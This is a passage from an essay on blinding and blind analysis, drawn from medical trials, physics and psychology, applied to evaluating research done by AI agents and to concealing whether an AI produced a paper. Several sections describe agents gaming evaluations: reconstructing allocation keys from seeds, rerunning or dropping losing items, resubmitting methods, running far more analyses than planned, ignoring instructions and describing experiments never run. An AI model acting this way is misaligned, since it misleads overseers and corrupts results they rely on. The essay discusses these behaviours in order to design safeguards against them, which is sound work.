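The two sets of results also conflict less than they appear to from 0.64 and 1.01, because an ROR of 0.9 would fit inside both uncertainty ranges and Pitre's two figures nearly agree. Pitre and colleagues do report a third figure, 1.04, after adjustment for other differences between trials, but it comes from a single study with the same number of trials as MetaBLIND, so it is probably the same evidence. Some other comparisons between trials do find a bias. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* reports that dental treatments looked better by 0.19 standard deviations in trials that didn't blind both patients and assessors. *Compelling evidence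 from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials* (Wang, Parpia and colleagues, 2024) also concludes that leaving assessors unblinded inflates results.

The comparisons within trials deserve more weight in judging whether knowing the condition changes people's scores, because they hold the patients constant. How much the average published result would change is much less certain. Moustgaard and colleagues recommend that trials keep blinding until someone has repeated their study.

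Unblinded assessors sometimes favour the older treatment. Page and colleagues list a group of trials comparing a new oral form of an eye-infection drug with the usual drip, in which unblinded assessors leaned towards the drip. This could be chance, but it would also happen if the doctors trusted the drip more.

Animal studies suggest that blinding matters more when scoring an outcome takes more judgement. *The Need for Randomization in Animal Trials* (Hirst, Howick and colleagues, 2014) combined 28 reviews covering about 120,000 animals and found almost no overall effect of blinding (−0.01 standard deviations). For neurobehavioural scores, where someone often has to judge how an animal moves or behaves, blinding reduced the apparent benefit by 0.06 standard deviations. It made no clear difference to measurements of brain tissue destroyed by a stroke. This pattern makes sense, but the effect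 on neurobehavioural scores is tiny, and Hirst and colleagues decided to separate these outcomes only after planning the study.

### Testing an agent's claim against a baseline

None of these figures measures how biased people are when they score an AI's work. But evaluators of AI work often judge subjective outcomes, such as explanations, plans and summaries, and blinding these evaluators takes far less work than running a second medical examination.

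Suppose a research agent develops a new way to summarise medical papers and says it beats the baseline, the method a hospital already uses. Before seeing any summaries, the evaluator chooses 40 papers and writes down what "better" means, perhaps that a doctor could rely on the summary without reading the paper.

The agent then hands over its finished technique. A colleague runs both methods on all 40 papers, so the agent can't improve a weak summary afterwards. The colleague removes file names and dates, tosses a coin for each paper to decide which summary goes on the left, and stores the results of the tosses where the agent can't read them. A doctor who hasn't seen the agent's report picks the better summary in each pair. The colleague reveals the results of the tosses only after all 40 choices are final.

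| Paper | The doctor's choice | The key: where the new technique's summary was | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left | Right | Baseline |
| 2 | Right | Right | New technique |
| 3 | Left | Left | New technique |
| 4 | Right | Left | Baseline |

Suppose the new technique wins 22 of the 40 pairs. If the methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 64% of the time, so the agent's claim has almost no support. Now suppose the evaluator has read the report, knows which summary is which, and prefers the new technique in 27 of the same pairs, five more than before, all of them close calls. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about 4% of the time, and she would probably conclude that the technique works.

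The evaluator and the doctor might have different tastes. To measure the bias, the colleague could copy the pig experiment by showing several raters the same pairs of labeled summaries, with the labels swapped for a random half of the raters. If people tend to prefer whichever summary is labeled "new", the label must be influencing them.

### Keeping the key from the agent

An AI agent, unlike a mouse, can read the allocation list if it is in the agent's project folder. Monaghan, Agudelo and colleagues (2021), in *Blinding in Clinical Trials*, mention human researchers who broke blinds by comparing pills or looking at restricted notes to find out which treatment each participant was getting.

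Moving the file may not be enough. Programs usually shuffle items using a starting number called a seed, and the same seed produces the same order. If the agent wrote the shuffling script and chose the seed, it can reconstruct the key without opening the file. The colleague should therefore shuffle the items herself, using a seed or coin flips that the agent never sees.

The raters' choices need the same protection. An agent that could see the key and the choices as they came in might rerun the papers on which it was losing, or drop a few as "unsuitable". It could do this without intending to deceive, since dropping bad data is a normal part of analysis. Some of the agents in Chen's experiment did something similar when they resubmitted unchanged methods.

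### Where the blind fails

A summary's formatting may show the scorer which method produced it. If the new technique puts everything under bold headings while the baseline writes plain paragraphs, a doctor who has heard about the headings can tell which summary is which from the first pair. Drug trials have a similar problem when side effects reveal who received the drug, so researchers sometimes use an "active placebo" that mimics those effects. The equivalent here would be to tell the baseline to use headings too. A colleague could also strip the formatting from both summaries, unless the formatting is supposed to be the improvement.

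Another option, which Born calls "max blinding", is to choose raters who don't know what the experiment is about. They would still notice two styles of summary, but wouldn't know which one anyone hoped would score higher. All the summaries in this example come from AI, so blinding hides only the method that produced them. Hiding whether a person or an AI did the work is a different precaution.

Blinded raters also can't correct choices made before they started scoring. Suppose the agent had noticed that its summaries were longer and proposed counting how many findings each summary mentions. The raters would count honestly and the new technique would win, whether or not longer summaries were better for doctors. The agent could get a similar advantage by picking the papers, or by spending two days tuning its own technique and none on the baseline. The evaluator should therefore choose the measure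 and the papers, and check that the agent put reasonable effort into both methods.

Finally, the evaluator might read only the agent's account of the test. If raters preferred the new technique in 22 of 40 cases, the agent could truthfully write that "blinded raters preferred the new technique in a majority of cases", and an evaluator who expected the technique to work might not ask for the number. The colleague can prevent this by sending the choices and the key directly to the evaluator. Keeping the result from whoever analyses the data is a further safeguard against a different bias.

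### Asking raters to guess

One way to test the blind is to ask the raters which condition they think they scored. The doctor would guess which summary in each of the 40 pairs came from the new technique, and should get about 20 right if she can't tell which is which. In a trial of a treatment meant to evoke rhythmic brain activity in people with Alzheimer's disease, *Safety, tolerability, and efficacy estimate of evoked gamma oscillation* reports that 97% of the clinical raters were unsure which patients had received the real treatment.

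However, correct guesses don't prove that the blind failed. Suppose the new technique really is better, and the doctor prefers its summary in 30 of 40 pairs. If she assumes that the better summary came from the new technique, she will guess right in those 30 pairs without any clue except quality. Monaghan and colleagues explain that such guesses can't be reliably separated from hunches about whether a treatment works, which is one reason CONSORT, the main reporting guideline for clinical trials, no longer recommends the test.

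The same problem appears in *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking?*, an analysis of 98 patients in a trial of spinal manipulation for back pain. Patients in the placebo group tended to believe they had received the real treatment, and their wrong guesses balanced the correct guesses in the treated group, so the blinding seemed to have worked overall. But the treatment's apparent effect was much larger among patients classed as unblinded. Knowing their treatment may have made them report less pain, or they may have guessed their treatment because they felt better. The patients scored their own pain, but a rater's guesses would be just as ambiguous.

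Asking the doctor for guesses can also do harm, because it encourages people to look for clues. If the colleague wants guesses, she should wait until the doctor has finished all 40 pairs, and then ask for reasons as well. A reason such as "it had headings" suggests that the formatting revealed the condition, but "it was more accurate" may only mean that the summary was good.

In *Assessment of blinding to treatment allocation in studies of a cannabis-based medicine*, Wright, Duncombe and Altman (2012) used data from 666 people with multiple sclerosis to test whether things that could have revealed the treatment to patients were related to how well it seemed to work. This test didn't rely on guesses. The colleague could similarly compare the pairs of summaries that look alike with those that don't. If the new technique won 20 of the 25 pairs with different layouts but only 7 of the 15 that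 looked alike, she should suspect that the doctor had recognised the layout, although the headings may simply have made the summaries easier to use.

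## Hiding the result until the method has been judged

Blinded scoring protects the measurements, but an analyst who can see the result may keep adjusting the method until the result looks right. Once the epidemiologist knows that leaving out the 412 people widens the gap in blood pressure, she can hardly judge that choice purely as data cleaning. Physicists deal with this by hiding the result from themselves until they have settled the method. Psychologists and journal editors seek similar protection by fixing or judging the method before anyone knows the result.

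### How physicists hide the answer

In 1932 Frank Dunnington measured the ratio of the electron's charge to its mass. He needed the exact angle between his electron source and his detector to calculate the ratio, so he hid the result from himself by asking his machinist to make the angle close to 340 degrees, but not exactly. He finished his corrections before he learned the true angle. Klein and Roodman (2005), in *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, quote his warning that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value".

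Four measurements of the speed of light from 1930 to 1940 were all about 17 kilometres per second too low. A later review suggested that investigators look for errors until their result is close to the accepted value, and then stop. Klein and Roodman call this stopping bias and think it is probably the most common bias in their field. Every error an investigator corrects may be real, but errors stay in if correcting them would have moved the result away from the accepted value.

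Klein and Roodman also looked at about 80 measurements of four particle properties. The results tended to be closer to the average at the time than to the value physicists accept today. This is only circumstantial evidence, because laboratories that shared a faulty technique would produce the same pattern.

One way to prevent stopping bias is a hidden offset. A computer adds a secret number, d, to the true estimate, x, and shows the analyst only x + d. Suppose that earlier studies put the effect of night work at 3 points, and that the computer has picked d = −6.2:

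| Stage of the analysis | True estimate, x (hidden) | What the analyst sees, x + d |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 4.5 | −1.7 |
| After removing duplicate records | 3.1 | −3.1 |
| After correcting for a faulty blood pressure cuff | 1.4 | −4.8 |

An analyst who could see the true estimates would be tempted to stop at 3.1, before finding the faulty cuff. With the offset, −3.1 looks no more right than −1.7, so she has to finish her checks. She learns d only after that, and subtracting it gives 1.4.

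An offset is enough for someone who expects a particular number, but the epidemiologist expects a direction. She can see that both corrections lowered the estimate, which is bad news for her hypothesis whatever d is. The KTeV experiment, which studied particles called kaons, therefore also used a secret sign:

shown value = s × x + d, where s is either 1 or −1

While the sign is hidden, nobody can tell whether a correction raises or lowers the actual result. The KTeV team had to reveal the sign early to finish calculating its uncertainties, but it kept the offset secret until a week before it announced the result.

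Physicists looking for very rare events often use a closed signal region instead. In the E791 experiment, which searched for a rare kaon decay, the team hid all the events in the region where the decay would show up. They chose their selection rules using events outside it, then opened the region and found it empty. If they had seen the hidden events first, they could have found something unusual about almost any of them and used it as a reason to keep that event or throw it out.

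Small biases in selection can add up to a false signal. In an example from Klein and Roodman, 2,500 background events go through ten filters, each of which should keep 90% of the events that reach it. If the filters keep 1% too many on average, the excess looks like a signal of about three standard deviations.

A third method is to scramble the labels, so the analyst doesn't know which group is which. MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter recommended blind analysis to other sciences in a 2015 essay in *Nature*. MacCoun told Stanford News (2015) that researchers can continue the analysis after lifting the blind, but have to report anything they add as "post-blind" and less credible.

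Blind analysis takes longer to design, and some scientists feel they waste time looking at fake data, according to Symmetry's *The facts and nothing but the facts*. Blind analysis also can't correct a fault in the instrument or the general approach. Klein and Roodman found that in their examples, blinding slowed the analysis only because people checked their work more carefully before looking at the result.

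### Committing to a method in advance

Preregistration means publicly recording the hypothesis, method and planned analysis before collecting data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked (p-hacking). *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends blind analysis as an alternative for psychologists. An analyst working with masked data can still adapt the analysis to oddities in the data that someone writing a plan months earlier might not have foreseen. But blind analysis needs at least two people, one to mask the data and another to design the analysis.

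Both methods restrict the analyst, but reviewers still see the result and may dislike it. Results-blind review withholds the result from them, as Mahoney did with one group of referees. Norbert Fuhr, a computer scientist, argued for this in a talk summarised in *Frontiers of Information Access Experimentation for Research and Education* (Bauer, Carterette and colleagues, 2023). He complained that leading conferences and journals on search technology accept only papers that report better performance, and that this tempts doctoral students to cheat.

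In a registered report, reviewers assess the plan for a study before the researchers collect data, and the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, provided the researchers follow the plan.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis in each paper was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Scheel and colleagues think that less publication bias and fewer false positives in registered reports could plausibly explain part of the difference.

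Researchers may also choose registered reports for riskier ideas, or for repeating findings they doubt. This could explain a lot of the gap, but probably not all of it. Statistical power is a study's chance of detecting a real effect, so ordinary studies with 80% power would find support only 80% of the time even if every hypothesis they tested were true. MacCoun similarly told Stanford News that the share of significant results in many fields is "too good to be true" for the sample sizes.

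Selective publication alone would have to be extreme to explain the gap. If ordinary studies also supported 44% of their hypotheses, supportive results would need about 30 times the odds of publication to make up 96% of the papers. Medical editors tested for this bias favoured positive results by an odds ratio of only about 1.3. Most of the selection therefore probably happens before a paper reaches an editor, when researchers abandon disappointing studies or reanalyse them.

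Registered reports change how both authors and reviewers behave, so the 52-point gap doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from reviewers judging the method without the result. This is the comparison's main weakness as evidence about observer expectancy.

### A sealed study by a research agent

The epidemiologist could combine blind analysis with results-blind review, with help from a colleague who has no stake in the answer:

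1. The colleague renames the day and night workers "A" and "B" by tossing a coin, adds a different secret amount to each group's blood pressure readings, and keeps the key where the agent can't read it.
2. The agent cleans the masked data, writes the analysis code and states a verdict rule. The colleague freezes all of it.
3. The epidemiologist reads the method without any estimates. She writes down whether she would trust it if it found a gap, and whether she would trust it if it found none.
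4. The colleague runs the frozen code on the real data, and a program applies the verdict rule.

The coin toss acts as the secret sign and the added amounts as the offset. Shuffling the labels among individual employees would also hide the answer, but the agent and the epidemiologist would then miss a serious problem if most of the 412 excluded people worked nights. With the labels A and B, they can see that the exclusions came mainly from one group without knowing which answer this favours. The colleague has to apply any rule that depends on the actual readings, such as dropping impossible values, before she masks the data.

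The mask doesn't hide how precise the estimate is. An agent could still make a significant result more likely, in either direction, by using less cautious methods to narrow the uncertainty range, as some of Bertran's agents did. The epidemiologist has to catch this in step 3, before she has seen a result that could make her lenient.

The verdict rule has to contain numbers. If the uncertainty range is again 0.2 to 5.8 points, a rule that requires the whole range to be above zero gives "supported", while one that requires it to be above 1 gives "inconclusive". Either rule could be reasonable, but she should choose one before seeing the range.

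Verdicts need this protection because they can change even when the estimates don't, as when the share of Claude Code's verdicts that were supportive went from 10% to 90%. People's verdicts are also only loosely related to their estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues cite an analysis of the 73 human teams in the immigration study, in which the share of supportive tests explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

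Some agent systems now include part of this procedure. *EviGraph* (2026) describes one in which the agent must compare its results with a preregistered prediction and report "supported", "mixed" or "unsupported". A language model still chooses the verdict, so a fixed numerical rule would leave less room for interpretation.

Even a numerical rule works only if the program applies the right one. *Layered Mutability* (2026) reports a pilot study whose researchers recorded their decision rule two days before the run. The script that printed the verdict used a different rule, and they corrected it 42 seconds after recording the verdict. Both rules happened to give the same answer. The researchers acknowledge that the dates came from their own private files, which don't prove much to an outsider, and they plan to use a public timestamp service for the main study.

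These projects show that researchers can build systems that hide a result until someone has judged the method. None measured whether people find more faults in an agent's method when they judge it before seeing the result.

### Thousands of analyses before the registered one

Preregistration protects a traditional study partly because the data don't exist yet. An agent often starts with the complete dataset, so it could run thousands of analyses, pick the best one and then "register" it. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested how much choice a researcher has by varying the model, instructions and other details of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways language models' estimates. Of 2,430 versions, some showed a strong human-like bias, some showed none and some showed the reverse.

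Vaccaro's preregistration template asks researchers to disclose their pilot work, including how many prompts and models they tried. This is useful, but it relies on researchers to remember and admit what they did. An automatic log of every attempt is better.

A written plan isn't enough to restrain an agent. In the immigration study, Claude Code's plans implied an average of about 20 statistical models per run, but it ran 2.6 times as many and exceeded its plan every time. The human teams ran 1.8 times as many as they had planned. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), agents had instructions not to read the folders from earlier runs, but the computer's permissions would have let them. For a sealed study, the colleague should withhold the data instead of asking the agent not to look at it.

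Shin had an agent search for better ways to combine economists' forecasts of euro-area growth. The agent could edit one script but not the scoring program, and a log recorded all 661 experiments across three searches. Shin collected the data for the final test only after the searches had ended, and used them once.

| Search | Change in error on the search data | Change in error on the later data |
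|---|---|---|
| 1 | −14% | −6% |
| 2 | −49% | −19% |
| 3 | −19% | +9% |

The changes are relative to a simple average of the forecasts. All three methods looked better than the average during the search, but one was worse on the later data. Those data covered only 36 quarters, so even the two successes could be partly luck. The log also showed the agent drifting from an instruction not to combine its method with others, which would not have been visible from the final scores alone.

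People can also cheat by repeating the whole sealed procedure until it gives the answer they want. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which every audit that someone starts uses up part of a fixed allowance for error, even if they abandon it. For example, if the epidemiologist plans up to 20 tests, she could require each to meet a threshold of 0.25% instead of 5%. If the tests are independent and there is no real effect, her chance of at least one false positive would be about 5%, compared with 64% at the 5% threshold. The protocol calls for an independent authority to hold the records, but Ning and colleagues ran their demonstrations without one, so they haven't yet tested that part.

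The remedy is different when a language model does the measuring, for instance by sorting thousands of patients' notes. A researcher can reword the prompt until the model gives the answer she wants. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest registering the prompt and then using the first suitable model that a company releases afterwards, so that nobody can have tuned the prompt to that model.

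They tested this with two tasks in which there was no real effect to find. The first asked models which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories. The second day had fewer calories 50% of the time, and they counted a prompt as a successful hack if the model chose that day at least 53% of the time. In 32 of 44 cases (73%), a prompt that succeeded with one model failed with the next model. The same happened in 17 of 23 cases (74%) in the second task, which was about detecting AI-written peer reviews. In a preregistered test on a model released later, 6 of 7 hacks failed.

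The food result is less impressive than it looks. Each test used only 100 pairs of days, and a model guessing at random would get at least 53% right about 31% of the time. A prompt that had succeeded by luck would therefore fail on the next attempt about 69% of the time, close to the observed 73%. The protocol protects against luck, but a new set of food diaries might work just as well. Waiting for a new model is at least quick, as the average wait during the study would have been about two weeks.

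There are good remedies for the agent's repeated attempts, as long as somebody else controls the data. A log can't record what the epidemiologist does with her own copy on another computer.

### Answers the agent already knows

If an agent read the published answer during training, hiding the result in the data doesn't keep the agent from knowing it. The obvious remedy is to mask the names. Cuccarese (2026), in *Epistemic Blinding*, asked a Claude model to rank possible targets for cancer drugs from a table of numbers, once with the real gene names and once with codes such as "Gene_088". In colorectal cancer, the well-known gene KRAS ranked first under its own name and fifth under its code. With the name visible, the model justified its ranking by mentioning existing drugs, which weren't in the table.

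Across four cancers, masking changed 16% of the top 20 genes on average, though some of this may be ordinary variation between runs. The masked and unmasked versions found the same number of targets with approved drugs. Masking can also fail when a number is enough to identify the gene. For example, a gene mutated in 42% of colorectal tumours is almost certainly KRAS. Cuccarese suggests grouping or removing such numbers.

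In some tasks, memory seems to do nearly all the work. *Identity or Evidence?* (2026) tested a model on 286 decisions about clinical outcomes:

| What the model received | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Names and evidence | 78.3% |
| Evidence with the names masked | 53.1% |
| Names without the evidence | 83.6% |

Always giving the most common answer would have been right 52.1% of the time. But the masked version also hid the names of diseases and traits, which a model may legitimately need to interpret the numbers. Similarly, the epidemiologist's agent has to identify the age column before it can adjust for age. She should mask only what is necessary to hide the answer.

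A colleague can test the masking by asking a model to guess what was hidden. In *Identity or Evidence?*, a model identified the gene behind the code in only 2 of 72 attempts. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) also scores each guess against a treatment from a randomly chosen trial, which shows how often a guess would seem right by chance.

Freezing a forecasting method as code also helps auditors detect remembered results. *JockeyBench* (2026) tested agents on forecasting past horse races, and hid the meaning of the data columns in some control runs. Some of the agents wrote a forecasting program that then ran without the language model. An agent that remembered who had won could use that knowledge only by writing it into the program, where an auditor could find it. The researchers searched 431 records of these agents' work, from the main test and the control runs,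 and found no recalled results.

Masking is only partly effective when the research question is well known, because the agent may recognise the dataset from its structure. An agent that knows most published studies found night work harmful can also choose methods that tend to show harm, even if it can't tell which group worked nights. The safest test uses data collected after the model was trained.

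### Bugs that only a strange result reveals

Sometimes a ridiculous result is the first sign of a bug. If the agent's code treats 999, which marks a missing value, as a real blood pressure, the epidemiologist might notice only when she sees a gap of 60 points. A secret offset of a few points wouldn't hide this bug, because the gap would still be absurd. The offset would hide a bug that changes the gap by 2 points, but she couldn't reliably spot that bug from the true result either.

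The colleague can find some smaller bugs while the result is still hidden. She could add another 5 points to everyone in group A and run the code again. If the difference between the groups doesn't change by 5, either the code has a bug or the method removes real effects.

The epidemiologist will find other bugs only after she reveals the result. Klein and Roodman see no reason to publish an answer that researchers know is wrong just because they reached it blind. They recommend correcting it and stating which steps came after the unblinding. The epidemiologist should also report her uncorrected estimate.

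The evaluator may look for bugs only if she dislikes the answer. To prevent this, she could decide beforehand to run a full check only if the gap exceeds 15 points in either direction. She will then miss a few bugs in ordinary-looking results, regardless of which side they favour.

### Research without a hypothesis

Much research starts with no particular hypothesis, so there is no single result to hide. Physicists who search for a new particle, for example, can't hide a signal region because they don't know the particle's mass. Blinding can also make people miss something obvious. Klein and Roodman quote a physicist whose team was looking for a rare decay and concentrated on removing background. When another laboratory reported that the decay was far more common than expected, the team looked at the right part of its data and found a signal that "could have been seen on the first day".

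The best remedy is to divide the data. The epidemiologist could let the agent explore the records of 2,000 employees freely and choose one hypothesis, then test it once on the other 4,000 using code fixed in advance. The uncertainty range would be about 22% wider than if she had used all 6,000 for the test. Researchers on the LIGO gravitational-wave experiment similarly developed a search using 10% of their data and left that part out of the final results.

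A good record of the exploration also helps, although it doesn't hide anything. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026) designed a system in which an agent explicitly records its hypotheses, tests, evidence and changes of belief, which would otherwise be buried in a long log. The agents in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* had to state whether each claim was exploratory. An evaluator can then see, for example, that the agent tried forty ideas before it found the one she likes.

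Some datasets are too small to divide. If the agent notices a pattern in the only twelve outbreaks of a disease on record, nobody can test it on a second set, and the pattern has to remain a hypothesis until there are more outbreaks.

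## Hiding whether a person or an AI did the work

A referee who judges a paper without seeing its result may still know that an AI agent produced the work. She might mark the paper down for that reason, or judge it less strictly because she expects the agent to be right. A journal can prevent both by hiding the source of the work. The epidemiologist wrote the agent's instructions, so the source can't be hidden from her, but her co-authors and the journal's referees could judge her paper without knowing whether a person or an AI did the analysis.

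### How people react to the source

No published study seems to have tested whether a statement about AI use, on its own, changes a human referee's rating of a full paper. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) say in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* that they know of none. The closest experiments use abstracts, which contain no data to check.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, recruited 69 readers who knew some machine learning. They read abstracts in three versions: the original, one that a small language model had written from the paper, and one in which the model had edited the original. About half of the readers knew which version they had, and the others had to guess. The guessers were right in 35 of 98 attempts, roughly what chance would produce, and took 20 of the 33 fully AI-written abstracts for human work. Readers also rated their trust in each abstract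 on a scale from −2 to 2:

| Version | Readers who had to guess | Readers who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Written by a person, edited by AI | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| Written by AI | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Akpinar and colleagues conclude that openness about AI use increases trust, but almost all of the increase was in the two versions that a person worked on. The fully AI-written abstracts went from the highest average trust to the lowest, although with so few readers this change in order could easily be due to chance.

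The guessers are also an odd comparison group, because the task encouraged them to look for clues. One blamed an AI for "unnecessarily complicated phrases" that a person had written. Another first thought a human-written abstract came from a non-native speaker of English, then suspected an AI. A referee who isn't thinking about AI might read quite differently.

In a larger experiment, *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (Hazra, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 297 people with a computer science background each edited three abstracts for an imaginary conference. They started from either a published abstract or a version by GPT-4o, and about half of them knew which. Then 159 reviewers compared the edited abstracts with the published ones. The reviewers never learned the source, which makes the experiment easy to misread.

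| Starting text | Did the author know the source? | Average size of the edits, in characters | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

None of the differences in acceptance was statistically significant. Reviewers who didn't know the source therefore accepted abstracts that began as AI drafts about as often as the others, but the experiment doesn't show what they would have done if they had known. It also tested only the writing. People had done all the underlying research, and an abstract counted as accepted if at least two of three reviewers thought it did the research more justice than the published version. The authors, however, changed human-written text less when they knew its source.

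An earlier study, *The Great AI Witch Hunt* (Hadan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), had similar results with only 17 reviewers. These experienced reviewers read original, AI-paraphrased and AI-generated abstracts without labels, and their quality ratings didn't differ detectably between the three types. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated AI involvement lowest for the paraphrased abstracts, at 2.7, compared with 4.4 for the originals and 5.1 for the generated ones.

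Real conference reviews look less neutral toward AI-assisted work. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from machine learning conferences, and used word frequencies to estimate which texts had substantial help from AI. At ICLR, human reviewers gave AI-assisted papers an average of 4.15 out of 10 and other papers 5.12. The gap was about a point among weak papers and close to zero among strong ones.

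Reviewers may forgive signs of AI in a good paper and resent them in a poor one. But Sharma and colleagues classed each paper as weak or strong from a single other review, which is a rough guide to quality. The AI-assisted papers in the weak group may actually have been worse than the other papers in that group.

### How AI reviewers react

Leysen and colleagues tested the effect of the label directly, but on AI reviewers. They took 150 papers submitted to ICLR 2027, which requires a section on AI use, and replaced only that section's text. Six AI models then reviewed up to nine versions of each paper, producing 23,652 reviews.

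Disclosing AI help with writing, code or research did not significantly change any model's ratings. Three of the six models gave significantly lower ratings when a statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, with the authors reviewing each step. The largest average drop was Gemini 4 Argon's, at 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 10. Ratings moved in steps of two points, so this drop came from a minority of papers. The model lowered its ratings of 44 papers and raised its ratings of 8. All six models gave lower ratings when the statement attributed the entire paper to AI, by between 0.22 and 4.12 points.

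Even a small average drop in ratings can get some papers rejected. Leysen and colleagues simulated a conference that accepts the best 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer's ratings, and had one accepted paper at a time disclose an AI agent's work. For the reviewers with a significant penalty, 8 to 18 percentage points more of these papers were rejected with the disclosure than when they were reviewed again without it. Human referees might react more strongly or hardly at all. The study also used only one wording for each level of AI use, and among the statements that admitted AI use, only the one about an AI author didn't say that the human authors took responsibility.

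AI judges can favour AI-assisted work even when it isn't labelled. In *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026), 35 student teams wrote 70 one-page research proposals, counting first drafts and revisions, and about half the teams worked with AI. GPT-4.1, whose instructions didn't mention the source, gave the AI-assisted proposals an average of 3.90 out of 5 and the others 3.76. Human reviewers gave both groups an average of 3.6.

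The gap is suggestive, but the evidence for it is weak. Teams with and without AI worked on the same research question in only one of 20 cases, so differences in topic could explain some of the gap. The main comparison also counted a team's draft and revision as two independent proposals, which makes the result look more certain than it is. It is unclear whether the human reviewers knew which teams had used AI, so the equal scores they gave don't show that disclosing AI use is harmless.

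Sharma and colleagues found that reviews written with AI help were lenient towards weak papers in general. These reviews seemed especially kind to AI-assisted papers because more of those papers were weak. If GPT-4.1 does prefer AI-assisted writing, though, removing the label won't help, because the preference is for something in the text.

### How concealment works and fails

The simplest way to hide the source is to remove the statement about AI use. Leysen and colleagues replaced only that section, and in a few papers the AI reviewers noticed that the replacement didn't match the rest of the paper.

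Layout can also reveal the source. In *Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026), ten experts rated five AI-written papers and 15 human ones. The researchers first removed the human papers' original templates, fonts and layouts. But they had chosen highly cited human papers, so an expert with years in the field may well have already read some of them.

A more thorough method is to rewrite everything in one style. Chen and colleagues tested whether AI models could still tell which student proposals came from teams that had used AI. GPT-4.1 was right 67% of the time before the rewrite and 60% after it, compared with about 50% for guessing. A model trained for the task was right 67% and 66% of the time. Unifying the style therefore seems to hide some of the obvious signs of AI use but not every difference, though both models still misjudged at least a third of the rewritten proposals.

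If an AI rewrites the papers, every human paper becomes partly AI-written, and the rewriting could introduce mistakes or smooth over a muddled passage that a referee ought to see. Rewriting may also change how much people trust the text. In one of Hadan's analyses, reviewers rated the AI-paraphrased abstracts as more honest than the originals, although a simpler test found no clear difference.

*Evaluating science* (Shcherbiak, Habibnia and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment at a 2023 conference on decision-making in which concealment clearly failed. Each of 217 reviewers judged four abstracts, knowing that an AI had written one of them but not which. ChatGPT had produced the AI abstracts from little more than the name of a subfield, and the studies in them were made up. Reviewers rated these abstracts about 4 points out of 10 higher than the others for the likelihood that an AI had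 written them, and nearly 3 points lower for the quality of the research.

The low marks may reflect prejudice, but the invented studies may also have deserved them. Reviewers could have disliked an abstract because they suspected an AI wrote it, or suspected an AI because the study was thin. The second explanation would help explain why Akpinar's readers were so much worse at guessing, because the AI-written abstracts they read summarised real papers and had no invented study to raise suspicion.

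The conference reviewers also knew how many AI abstracts to expect. Suppose a phrase is five times as common in AI abstracts as in human ones. If one abstract in four is AI-written, finding the phrase in an abstract raises the chance that AI wrote it from 25% to 63%. If only one in twenty is AI-written, the chance rises from 5% to 21%, and people will have written about four out of five of the abstracts that arouse suspicion. Partial concealment can therefore be worse for human authors than open disclosure, especially if referees mistake the English of non-native speakers for AI writing.

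### Prejudice or evidence

The main argument for hiding the source is that referees should judge the work regardless of who or what produced it. Leysen and colleagues ask whether a paper deserves a lower rating because a master's student collected the data instead of the senior researcher. They note that their AI reviewers marked papers down without checking any code or data. Penalizing AI use also rewards authors who play down the AI's role, and those who used it most have the most to gain from doing so.

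Hiding the source guards against bias in favour of AI as well as bias against it. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), more than 100 researchers in language technology wrote research ideas or reviewed human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. The reviewers judged the AI's ideas more novel and slightly less feasible. If they had known the source, a sceptic could have attributed the novelty scores to enthusiasm for AI.

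The argument against hiding the source is that knowing the source can help a reviewer judge the work. In the ICLR papers that Sharma and colleagues sorted by quality, about 52% of the AI-assisted papers fell into the weakest group, compared with 28% of the others. Human reviewers gave the scores, so prejudice against AI-assisted work could explain some of this gap. Agents also have characteristic faults that even a careful reader can't find in the text, such as describing experiments they never ran.

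Suppose 10 of 100 submitted papers are an agent's work, and invented results appear in 20% of those and 2% of the rest. An editor has time to check the records behind ten papers. If she picks them at random, she can expect to find about 0.4 papers with invented results. If she knows which ten are the agent's and checks those, she can expect to find two.

Knowing whether a person or an AI did the work may matter most when the referee agrees with the conclusion. A referee who expected night work to raise blood pressure has little reason to check the logs of a study that finds it does, but knowing that an AI agent ran the analysis would give her a reason to check. Hiding the source could therefore worsen referees' bias toward results they agree with, though nobody has tested this.

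Learning that an agent did the work can reasonably lower a referee's confidence in a result she can't check. But lowering the paper's score is a crude response, because it penalizes honestly reported work as much as invented data. Checking the records of the work can distinguish the two. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025), an automated auditor looked for four faults in the work of AI research systems. It did little better than chance with only the paper, and much better with the logs and code as well.

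An auditor needs to know what the AI did before deciding what to check, but disclosure statements often focus on the wrong things. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) surveyed 109 computer scientists, who thought disclosure most necessary for research design and for tasks with little human involvement. Yet the 13,867 real statements it analysed frequently disclosed help with writing, which the scientists considered less important.

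### Judging first and auditing afterwards

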